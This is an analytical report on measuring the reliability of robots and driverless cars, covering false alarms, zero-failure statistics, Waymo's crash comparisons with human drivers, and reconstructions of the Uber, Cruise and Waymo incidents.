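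The direction of the cry-wolf effect probably carries over. Rein and colleagues report that professional air traffic controllers generally found their conflict tool's false alerts unacceptably frequent, and F-16 pilots who use Auto GCAS had similar concerns about a single false fly-up. Training doesn't make a false alarm less disruptive. The exact percentages and response times are much less likely to carry over, since they depend on workload, stakes and how easily people can check an alarm.

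Trained operators also have a binding procedure, which most participants lacked. Manzey and colleagues recommend one wherever a miss would be far worse than a false alarm and people cannot check whether an alarm is true. They cite the collision-avoidance system in airliners, whose warnings pilots normally have to follow without judging whether each one is true. A robot operator could work under a similar rule, such as keeping the robot stopped after an alarm until a second sensor shows that the area is clear. Such a rule should protect against the cry-wolf effect better than asking people to stay alert, but it doesn't give the operator more time to respond.

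These experiments differ most from current plans for fleets in the number of robots. Jiang and colleagues' learned system made 10.7 requests in ten minutes, and the robot took an average of 11 seconds to recover after each one. If every request occupied the supervisor for that long, five robots would take up 589 of the 600 seconds, and a sixth would overload the supervisor even if the requests were evenly spaced. Real requests would overlap with far fewer robots, especially when rain or a network fault affects several at once. A warehouse robot should need help far less often than one exploring rough ground, but its owner would have to measure how often it needs help and how long each request takes before deciding how many robots one person can supervise.

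## What trials and fleet records can show about reliability

The owner of a warehouse robot can find out within days how often it signals for help, but learning how often it injures people takes far longer because a robot that is fit for use should hardly ever do so. The owner usually has records from a period in which nobody got hurt, and needs to work out how high the injury rate could still be.

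### The rule of three

Suppose a robot has the same unknown probability *p* of failing in every trial, and no trial affects another. The chance that it completes *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

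*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After fifty clean runs, the failure rate could therefore be about 6%. It may well be much lower, but a robot that fails on average once in 17 runs has roughly a 5% chance of completing fifty runs without a failure. The 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 after one failure, 6.3 after two and 7.8 after three.

The rule overstates reliability when trials share conditions that affect their outcomes. If the fifty runs took place in five sessions, and the lighting in each session determined the outcome of all ten of its runs, they amount to only five trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 45%. The rule also overstates reliability when a team picks its best result. Suppose a team tests twenty versions of a policy, each of which fails in 6% of runs. There is about a 60% chance that at least one version will complete fifty runs without a failure, even though it is no better than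 the others.

The same rule applies to dangerous failures per hour, with hours in place of trials. Showing that a robot has fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours takes about 3 million hours of operation without one. That is about 340 years of continuous operation for one robot, or 125 days for a thousand robots. But if they all operate in similar dry, well-lit warehouses, their record provides no evidence about how safe the robots are on a wet loading dock.

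### A 96% success rate on car production lines

In a recent trial at Mercedes-Benz plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, a humanoid robot with a learned policy took metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and put them on trays in the order each car needed. The robot was Apptronik's Apollo 2, running Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026), it succeeded 96% of the time in what Google describes as a pilot.

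The precision of that figure depends on the number of attempts, which Infobae does not report. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, the true rate could be from 80% to 99.9%. With 960 successes in 1,000 attempts, it would be between about 95% and 97%. Even then, at one attempt a minute, a robot with a 4% failure rate would fail about 19 times in an eight-hour shift, leaving people to deal with the failures.

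Like the success rates in the laboratory experiments, the 96% measures finished tasks, not harm. To estimate the rate of harm, Google would have to count injuries and dangerous movements separately, along with the hours that people spent within the robot's reach. Suppose the robot made 1,000 one-minute attempts beside a worker and injured nobody. With less than 17 hours of exposure, the upper bound on the injury rate would be about 0.18 per hour, or 180,000 per million hours. The pilot is good evidence that the robot can do useful factory work, but no trial of that size could show that it is safe beside people.

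### How many miles it takes to match human drivers

Driverless cars have worked among the public for much longer than humanoids have. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to prove their reliability. American drivers had caused or suffered 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, matching that rate with 95% confidence takes

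3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so the same test for injuries takes only 3.9 million miles.

Cars exactly as safe as human drivers would pass the 275-million-mile test only 5% of the time, and cars ten times as safe would pass about 74% of the time. Passing shows only that the cars are no worse than human drivers. If the cars' fatality rate were similar to the human one, estimating it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, over which about 96 deaths would occur.

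Kalra and Paddock also worked out how far cars must drive to prove that they are better than people. If λ₀ is the human fatality rate and λ₁ the lower rate of the cars, the required distance is

*n* = λ₁ × (1.645 + 0.842)² / (λ₀ − λ₁)².

The constants give 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. Because the difference between the rates is squared, smaller improvements take many more miles to prove. An improvement of 20% takes about 11 billion miles and one of 5% takes 215 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show safety by test-driving alone before release and would need other methods, such as simulation and tests of chosen scenarios.

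### The fatal crashes that involved Waymo's cars

Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis in the United States, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is almost exactly the distance in RAND's calculation, but the record includes deaths. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* counted three fatal collisions by late August 2026. The Waymo car was empty in all three, and none was considered Waymo's fault.

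In January 2025, a car hit an empty Waymo from behind in stopped traffic in San Francisco. The crash report filed with NHTSA (2025), the US road safety regulator, lists the Waymo's speed as 0 mph. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo that was slowing to turn and yielding to a pedestrian. Another driver then ran over the motorcyclist and fled, according to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona* (2025).

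The third death, in Dallas in August 2026, came after the 271.3 million miles. A Waymo travelling at 24 mph detected a pedestrian about 150 feet ahead as he stepped into the road from the opposite side, and it began to slow. An SUV hit the man and threw him into the Waymo's lane. According to *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026), the Waymo had slowed to about 5 mph by the time he struck its left rear side. A count of fatal crashes includes this one even though, on Waymo's account, the car detected the danger early and responded sensibly.

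Waymo's cars were in two fatal crashes in the 271.3 million miles. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compiled police records for four areas where Waymo operates. Human drivers there were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles off the freeways from 2021 to 2024. This is a better comparison than the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which includes rural highways and counts deaths rather than vehicles involved. At the local rate, human drivers would be in about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. A fleet no safer than they are would have two or fewer about 6% of the time, so the record suggests, but doesn't quite establish, that Waymo's cars are in fewer fatal crashes. Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result.

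Excluding crashes that other people caused would reduce Waymo's count to zero, but the human count would then have to exclude them too, since a careful human driver can also be hit while stopped at a red light.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Less severe crashes are common enough for firmer conclusions. Waymo compares its record with the number of crashes that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The approximate counts below are calculated from the percentage reductions and numbers of avoided crashes that Waymo publishes. The intervals come from an exact Poisson calculation, the usual method for small counts, and do not include uncertainty in the human crash rate.

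| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% less frequent than in the human benchmark, and those that injured cyclists were 86% less frequent. These reductions are far too large to be chance, so the main question is whether the benchmark is fair.

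To estimate the human crash rate, Waymo starts with police-reported crashes and official mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It counts every vehicle in a crash, so a collision between two human drivers counts twice, just as a Waymo counts whenever it is in a collision. Waymo then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since dense districts have more crashes. It also raises the human rate of injury crashes, because an estimated 32% of them are never reported to the police. It doesn't make this correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

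The last two adjustments make a large difference. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The weighting by district matters most in San Francisco, where Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues found a human rate of 1.27 for the wider urban area, which includes Oakland, and correcting for unreported crashes raises it only to about 1.9. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the two sources nearly agree after the same correction.

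Waymo's cars drive mostly in the denser parts of the San Francisco area, so some of that gap is justified. But San Francisco supplies more than half of the 1,024 expected crashes, so using the lower rate there would reduce the overall figure from 82% to about 71%. Also dropping the correction for unreported crashes would bring it to about 57%, though this understates the benefit because Waymo reports even minor alleged injuries. The size of the benefit depends on these debatable choices, but there is a benefit under all of them.

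The figures for individual cities call for more caution. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, where it had driven 8.6 million miles. The benchmark predicts about two such crashes over that distance. By the rule of three, zero crashes in 8.6 million miles is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 0.35 per million miles, which is higher than the human rate of 0.22.

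Small counts also affect the 95% figure. In Waymo's figures to December 2025, the reduction in serious-injury crashes was 92%, which again implies about three crashes. The improvement to 95% means that Waymo added none in the first half of 2026, when the benchmark predicted about 20. Part of this improvement may come from a delay in the records, because Waymo counts a crash in this category only if the police report confirms the severity, and lists it as unknown until the report arrives.

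Another objection is that many driverless taxis are empty, so there are fewer people to hurt. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anybody is inside, and that crashes that set off airbags fell by a similar amount. Empty seats are therefore unlikely to explain most of the reduction in injuries.

### The insurance institute's study

Teoh and colleagues work at or with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body that insurers fund. Their July 2026 study covers 2021 to 2024 and uses a different method to make driverless and human crashes comparable. Companies had to report even trivial contacts to the regulator, while human drivers often fail to report crashes with real damage. The researchers removed the trivial driverless crashes instead of adding an estimate of the unreported human ones.

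The study reduced 1,692 company reports to 977 separate incidents, then excluded cases such as those in which a person was driving the car or the arm of a parking gate struck it. Three researchers read the remaining descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police. They kept the doubtful cases, which raises the crash count for the driverless cars. This left 64 crashes of driverless Waymos in about 50 million miles.

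| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 million | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 million | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 million | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 million | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 64 | 50.0 million | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

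The overall reduction was 68%, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%. The combined human rate gives most weight to Phoenix and Los Angeles, where people drive most, but weighting the four areas by Waymo's mileage instead changes the overall reduction only to 67%.

Austin is the exception, with a crash rate 3% above the human rate, but that figure is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles, compared with 1.9 expected at the human rate. With one fewer crash, the rate would have been 48% below the human rate. The data are compatible with anything from an 87% reduction to nearly four times the human rate, so they are not evidence that Waymo drives worse there. By June 2026, after 21 million miles in Austin, Waymo's own comparison showed 84% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark.

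The study was only partly independent. The researchers chose the method and judged the crashes, but the companies supplied the crash descriptions and Waymo supplied its own mileage, since no US rule requires operators to report it. Without mileage from other companies, the researchers could not calculate their crash rates. Cruise, a rival that stopped driverless operation in 2023, had 41 comparable crashes, but the number of miles it drove is not public.

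In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026), IIHS president David Harkey says the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". Teoh and colleagues add that beating the average driver does not make a car safe, because that average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Cars that beat the average still reduce injuries if they replace ordinary driving without adding much traffic.

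### Wrong responses that crash rates leave out

A crash rate measures the whole vehicle, so a low one does not prove that the alarm is good. Suppose one car gets into danger once per million miles and its alarm misses half the dangers, while another gets into danger ten times per million miles and its alarm misses 5%. Both crash once every two million miles. If both moved to a city where they met 100 dangers per million miles, the car with the worse alarm would crash ten times as often as the other.

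Many wrong responses also hurt nobody. A Waymo drove past a school bus with its stop arms out, and no crash followed; the US accident investigator NTSB is examining the case. In San Diego, a Waymo stopped on light-rail tracks as the barriers came down, and its two passengers got out. The car then reversed through a barrier, according to Mondo's *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu*. Stopping is usually the safe response for a driverless car, but not on railway tracks. Because no train hit the car, the event would not appear in an injury count.

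Needless stops are hard to detect in crash data too. In August 2026, a driver in Denver ran into the vehicle in front and pushed it into a stationary Waymo. According to Westword, the two human drivers said the Waymo had stopped for no apparent reason, while the company said the car was yielding to a pedestrian at the kerb. Police cited the driver who was following too closely, but that doesn't show whether the stop was a false alarm.

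In Waymo's figures, rear-end injury crashes were only 48% below the benchmark, compared with 96% for intersection crashes, and they made up nearly half of the injury crashes involving its cars. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymos hardly ever ran into the car ahead, so in most of these crashes another vehicle probably hit the Waymo. But Waymos were hit from behind at a rate 40% below the human rate, although that difference could be due to chance. Sudden stops therefore don't seem to make Waymos more likely than other cars to be hit. However, Waymo's comparison excludes crashes in which a Waymo's stop makes two other vehicles collide without touching it, because police data don't count untouched vehicles either.

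### New places and changing software

The comparison covers surface streets in five urban areas with hardly any snow. Waymo had too few freeway miles for a separate analysis, and in November 2026 it suspended freeway driving after California barred its driverless cars from freeways, as CBS News' *Miami police cruiser and Waymo collide, sending 1 to the hospital* reports. The ban followed incidents, including driving into work zones, that no one could have predicted from the surface-street statistics. Waymo also plans to open in Denver, where it will face winter conditions that its published comparison does not cover.

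Waymo also combines all its driverless miles since 2020, although it has replaced the software many times. It argues that splitting the data would weaken the statistics, that researchers evaluate other car safety systems in the same way, and that recent miles carry the most weight. About a third of the total dates from the first half of 2026. But a fault in the latest release would barely change an average over 271 million miles.

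The rule of three gives the distance a new release must drive without a crash of a given severity to show that it has fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers. On Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so the release would have to drive about 14 million miles without one, which would take roughly a month at the fleet's early 2026 pace. For fatal crashes, at 2.2 per 100 million miles, it would take about 136 million miles, or nine months. Waymo will probably have changed the software again by then, and the public is exposed to any faults in the release during the test. A warehouse operator with twenty robots could never collect enough data for such a test.

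### Simulation

Developers therefore test new software in simulation before releasing it. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each human driver with its own software in simulation. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are useful evidence about deaths, because it will take years to drive enough miles to measure the death rate on the road.

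However, the sample consists of crashes that people caused. A car that never speeds and has no driver to get drunk will easily avoid many of them, and the sample contains no crashes of a kind that only a driverless car would cause. Reconstructing a crash also requires assuming how the other driver would have reacted to a car that behaved differently.

Comparisons with simulated human drivers have a similar problem. After one of its cars hit a child near a school, Waymo said its computer model suggested that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. That estimate depends on the approach speed assumed for the human. A driver who slows down because children are nearby may avoid the collision without reacting any faster.

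Running more simulations does not solve this. If a car drives a billion simulated miles without a serious crash, the rule of three puts its serious-crash rate below 3 per billion miles, but only in the simulator. Suppose that a car on real streets encounters something the simulator lacks once every 10 million miles, and that half of those events end in a serious crash. The real rate is then at least 50 per billion miles, more than four times the rate for Waymo's cars on the road. A developer can check a simulator by using it to predict the outcomes of real trips and comparing the results, but this works best for common events, which need simulation least.

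### Near misses

Near misses happen far more often than injuries, so a trial can measure their rate sooner. Suppose a warehouse robot passes dangerously close to someone once every 1,000 hours, and there is one injury for every 1,000 near misses, or one per million hours. Counting 100 near misses takes about 100,000 hours, or 11 robot-years, and measures their rate to within about 20%. Testing for injuries directly would take 340 robot-years.

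How much counting near misses instead of injuries shortens testing depends on the ratio between the two, and measuring that ratio requires data on injuries. Borrowing the ratio from forklifts or an older version of the robot assumes that the new robot's failures unfold in the same way, which may not be true. For example, an update could make the arm keep farther from people, reducing near misses tenfold, without making the robot any less likely to pour hot water over a hand it mistakes for part of the sink.

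The definition of a near miss can also make a less safe robot look better. If the operator counts sudden braking, a robot that brakes in time for a child looks worse than one that fails to detect the child and happens to miss. If the operator counts close passes to people instead, the distances usually come from the robot's own sensors, so a robot that fails to detect a person records no near miss. The data would then omit the most dangerous failures. People checking a random sample of footage from fixed cameras on the warehouse walls would find some of these failures, because the footage does not depend on what the robot detected.

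## Accidents and near misses in which the alarm or fallback failed

Investigators find out why an alarm failed by reconstructing the event from the vehicle's logs, sometimes to within a hundredth of a second. They establish what the sensors detected, how the software responded, whom it alerted and how much time was left. They can't learn this from crash rates or counts of near misses. Most public reconstructions concern driverless cars.

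These cases show how alarms fail but not how often, because accidents prompt investigations while alarms that work usually leave no public record. If a car's alarm prevented 999 collisions and missed one, people outside the company might hear only about the one it missed. A reconstruction can also make a failure look easier to avoid than it was, because readers already know which of many ambiguous sensor readings mattered.

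### Uber: a braking delay to avoid false alarms

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV running Uber's own driving software, with a safety driver at the wheel. The table, based on the timeline in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows how the software interpreted the woman as the car approached at about 44 mph.

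| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
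| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path | Plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | One-second delay before braking begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Warning sounds and a gentle slowdown begins |

Radar detected the woman when the car was about 350 feet away, and the software tracked her until the crash. However, it never classified her as a pedestrian, and it discarded her earlier positions whenever it reclassified her. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane would travel along it. A continuous record of her positions would have shown an object moving steadily across the road, even if the software could not classify it.

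A person crossing away from a crosswalk was foreseeable. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and their safety drivers told investigators that they occasionally met such pedestrians. Uber trained its drivers for this but did not design its software to account for pedestrians crossing there.

When the software detected an imminent collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had programmed this delay for emergencies so that the software could check the hazard or the safety driver could take over. The company told investigators it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. That worry may have had some basis, because other vehicles had rear-ended Uber's self-driving test cars 25 times in the previous 18 months, although the NTSB doesn't attribute those crashes to needless braking.

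The car did not alert the safety driver when the delay began. When the delay ended, the car could not avoid the crash within Uber's braking limits. Uber had not designed the software to brake hard just to soften an impact, so the car sounded a warning and began to slow gently.

Based on the logged speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact 1.2 seconds before the collision. It needed about 27 metres to stop at the maximum braking Uber allowed, 7 m/s². If it had braked that hard immediately, instead of after the delay, it would have reached the woman at about 17 mph instead of 39, and about 0.4 seconds later, which might have let her get clear. But Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up. With that limit, the impact speed would still have been above 30 mph, so removing the delay alone would have made little difference.

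The warning came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for any driver to use, since the drone pilots in the alarm experiments needed several seconds to respond even to a perfect alarm. The safety driver had been streaming a video on her phone and had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked up about a second before the crash and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start to respond.

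The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. The two safeguards also weakened each other. The software delayed braking because a person was supposed to intervene, but people tend to watch reliable automation less closely. Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one about five months before the crash, and supervisors rarely reviewed video from the driver-facing camera.

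The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off whenever the self-driving software was in control, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize one of two conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, the factory system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. It avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors. Thatcham Research, a British research centre, then drove the same model at a dummy with a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

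After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's braking system could stay on. It also made the software keep an object's history when the classification changed, gradually removed the one-second delay, and allowed hard braking to soften an impact. The company reported no increase in hard braking caused by false detections. Uber had accepted the dangerous delay to prevent such braking, which turned out to be a small problem, at least once the detection software had improved too.

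### Cruise: a fallback that dragged a pedestrian

Uber's car did too little after it detected the danger, whereas a driverless taxi in San Francisco made a pedestrian's injuries worse by carrying out its fallback. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her in front of the taxi, which belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then began the fallback.

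Cruise (2024) published a report it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their timelines. These are the main events, timed from when the Cruise car hit the woman.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The software's predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman could meet, but it does not consider a collision between them |
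| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The car issues its first steering and braking commands |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software records a side collision |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop on top of her |
| 1.83 | It begins to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to its video and sound |
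| 5.8 | A check on the wheels detects a fault and triggers a stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet |

Cruise's software chose its response to a collision partly by where the impact had occurred. The car was to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a person, but after a side collision it was to stop in the outermost lane, out of the way of traffic. To locate the impact, the software used the last tracked position of whatever the car had hit. The woman lay so close to the front of the car that its lidar, which measures distances with laser light, could detect only her raised leg. Her leg was bent out towards the next lane, so the software placed her at the car's side.

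The car was already in the outermost lane, so even after a side collision it should have stayed where it was. But its map labelled the edge of the lane incorrectly, so the car tried to move over. According to Exponent, the dragging required both errors.

Cruise's software got the woman's location wrong. The left camera showed her legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not track them. Better classification might have helped in Tempe but would not have helped here, because Cruise's software already treated any object that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person when it chose its response.

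Her legs eventually made a wheel slip, and a monitor for mechanical faults stopped the car, which could otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet. The monitor did not detect a person, but it worked as a second safeguard because it used wheel speeds instead of the lidar and camera data that the software had misinterpreted.

Remote staff in Arizona had no chance to prevent the movement, because the car stood still for only a twentieth of a second and they connected after it had begun to pull over. One later described seeing the woman thrown onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps, although Fortune (2024) reports that the investigation could not establish exactly what the team had seen. Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote staff after a collision, and suggests that Cruise may have preferred a quick pull-over because the public had criticised its cars for blocking traffic. Waiting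 in a traffic lane is also risky, but the possibility that somebody is under the car is a much stronger reason to keep it still.

It is less clear whether the car could have avoided hitting the woman. Koopman reads Exponent's data as showing that the car could have avoided her completely if it had begun braking when she entered its lane. Exponent's summary concludes that hitting her may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's collision. The answer depends on reaction time, because braking at 8 m/s² from 18.4 mph takes about 4.2 metres and she landed 6.6 metres ahead. That leaves less than 0.3 seconds for the software and brakes to respond, but the car took about half a second to issue its first command.

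That limit would have mattered less if the car had approached more slowly. The car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was crossing its lane, because the software correctly predicted that she would be out of the lane by the time the car arrived. It kept accelerating after she stopped in front of the Nissan. Exponent thought that a human driver probably couldn't have avoided her either, but that an attentive one would have found out what the car had hit before driving on.

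Communication after the crash was also poor. Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services; a bystander did. Cruise first labelled the crash minor. Its records show that an engineer told colleagues at 3:45 the next morning that the car had moved with the woman underneath. According to the *Order of Suspension* (2023) from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), the DMV then saw a video that ended at the first stop, and learned about the dragging from another agency. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had tried to play the full video and that a poor internet connection had probably interfered. The DMV suspended Cruise's permit on October 24 because it considered the cars unsafe and believed that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

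This record deserves more caution than the one from Tempe, because Cruise and General Motors were the law firm's clients. Koopman advises readers to assume that the reports show the company as favourably as possible. Smith's (2024) commentary notes that the investigation contains nothing about General Motors' internal discussions. The most damaging technical findings are still credible, since neither client had reason to invent them.

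Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that the same defect could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven just over 5 million. At those rates, the chance of such a collision in 5 million miles is between 5% and 39%, so driving more test miles would have been an unreliable way to find the defect. A test with a dummy under the front bumper might have exposed it in an afternoon. Cruise wrote new software and said it would have kept the car still.

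### Waymo: too many requests for help at once

On December 20, 2025, a power failure cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out the traffic lights at many junctions. Unlike Cruise's car, which moved before anyone could advise it, some of Waymo's cars blocked the streets while they waited for advice.

Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car asks remote staff to confirm that it can go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog built up. Some cars waited too long for an answer and added to the congestion. Torres (2025) describes videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo eventually paused the service, told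 the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

The company had introduced these requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. But once requests arrive faster than staff can answer them, the queue keeps growing. Suppose ten staff each answer two requests a minute, for a total of 20. Hardly any car waits if five requests arrive every minute, but if 26 arrive, the backlog grows by six a minute. After half an hour, 180 cars are waiting and a new request takes nine minutes to reach the front. Waymo did not publish how many requests it received, how many staff answered them or how long the delays were, so outsiders cannot tell how close its usual workload was to the limit.

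The same outage affected many cars, and their fallback of stopping to request help, which is reasonable for a single car, left them standing in the road. According to a commentary from Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have needed to free particular cars first. That is difficult for a system that handles each car's request separately.

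Waymo responded by sending its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This in effect raises the threshold for calling a person, which should shorten the queue but also removes a check. To judge whether the change is safe, an outsider would need to know how often remote staff had rejected a car's plan, but Waymo's account doesn't give that rate. The check mostly caused delay if staff rejected one plan in 100,000, but the cars needed it if they rejected one in 100. Where there is room, a car could keep the check and pull out of the traffic lane before asking, so that it would be in a safer place if the answer was slow.

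### Closed freeway lanes, before and after a recall

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025. The Washington Times (2026) reports that one of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into a construction zone near Phoenix on April 11, 2026, and that this happened five more times on April 19. Waymo's safety committee cut back freeway driving while engineers worked on the problem, according to Quartz (2026). On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones of a lane closure, and Waymo then stopped freeway rides altogether.

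CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* includes an account from Elliot Slade, a passenger that month. Slade said the car sped up despite construction signs, lights and police in the distance. The police chased it until it left the highway.

On June 8, Waymo decided to recall 3,871 cars. Because it owns them all, the recall meant updating their software. According to the recall notice, the software may have either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. For an alarm, the first would be a miss and the second a wrong response. A better construction-zone detector would correct only the miss.

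According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), every car capable of driverless operation had the new software by June 29. Waymo also changed its procedures to better identify planned construction zones and to let remote staff do more when a car enters one. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that freeway rides resumed in July.

On November 5, three Waymo cars entered closed lanes on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were slowing all the traffic behind them, a maneuver called a traffic break. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to make it slow down. On November 11, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard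 to public safety". Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets the same day, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026).

Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions and called them "largely isolated incidents", while the DMV called them recurring. The dates partly support both descriptions. The 16 entries into construction zones in these reports fell on only four days, so problems were rare, but when one occurred it usually affected several cars. Cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure. Each later car endangers workers as much as the first, which supports using a fleet-wide alarm that closes that stretch of road to every other car after the first wrong entry.

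The November entries prove that the recall did not eliminate the problem, but they don't show whether it reduced it. Before the recall, there were three days with entries in about six months of freeway service. Afterwards, there was one such day in about four months. At the old rate, four months would bring two such days on average, with a 41% chance of one or none. Waymo had also added freeway service in new cities, so the cars were probably driving more miles. The fix may have helped a great deal or hardly at all, and Waymo's low rate of injury crashes on surface streets doesn't show which.

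A car whose software recognises construction zones perfectly could still wrongly overtake the police cars in a traffic break. The break may involve no cones, signs or closed lanes, just police cars driving slowly, and overtaking a slow car is usually allowed.

### School buses, floods and the limits of a software fix

Two other recalls were similar. US drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's cars sometimes stopped or began to stop, then drove on while the lights were still flashing or the arm was still out. In Austin, where the school district documented 19 violations, one car drove on while a student was crossing the street.

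In these cases the car detected the bus and responded correctly at first, but its condition for moving again was wrong. Cruise's car had the same weakness when it moved again a twentieth of a second after first stopping. A latched fallback prevents this only if its release condition is right and the robot can check it reliably.

Waymo said all the affected cars had a software fix by November 2025. On November 9, 2026, the road safety regulator NHTSA announced an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the violations it was reviewing happened after the fix. In Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026.

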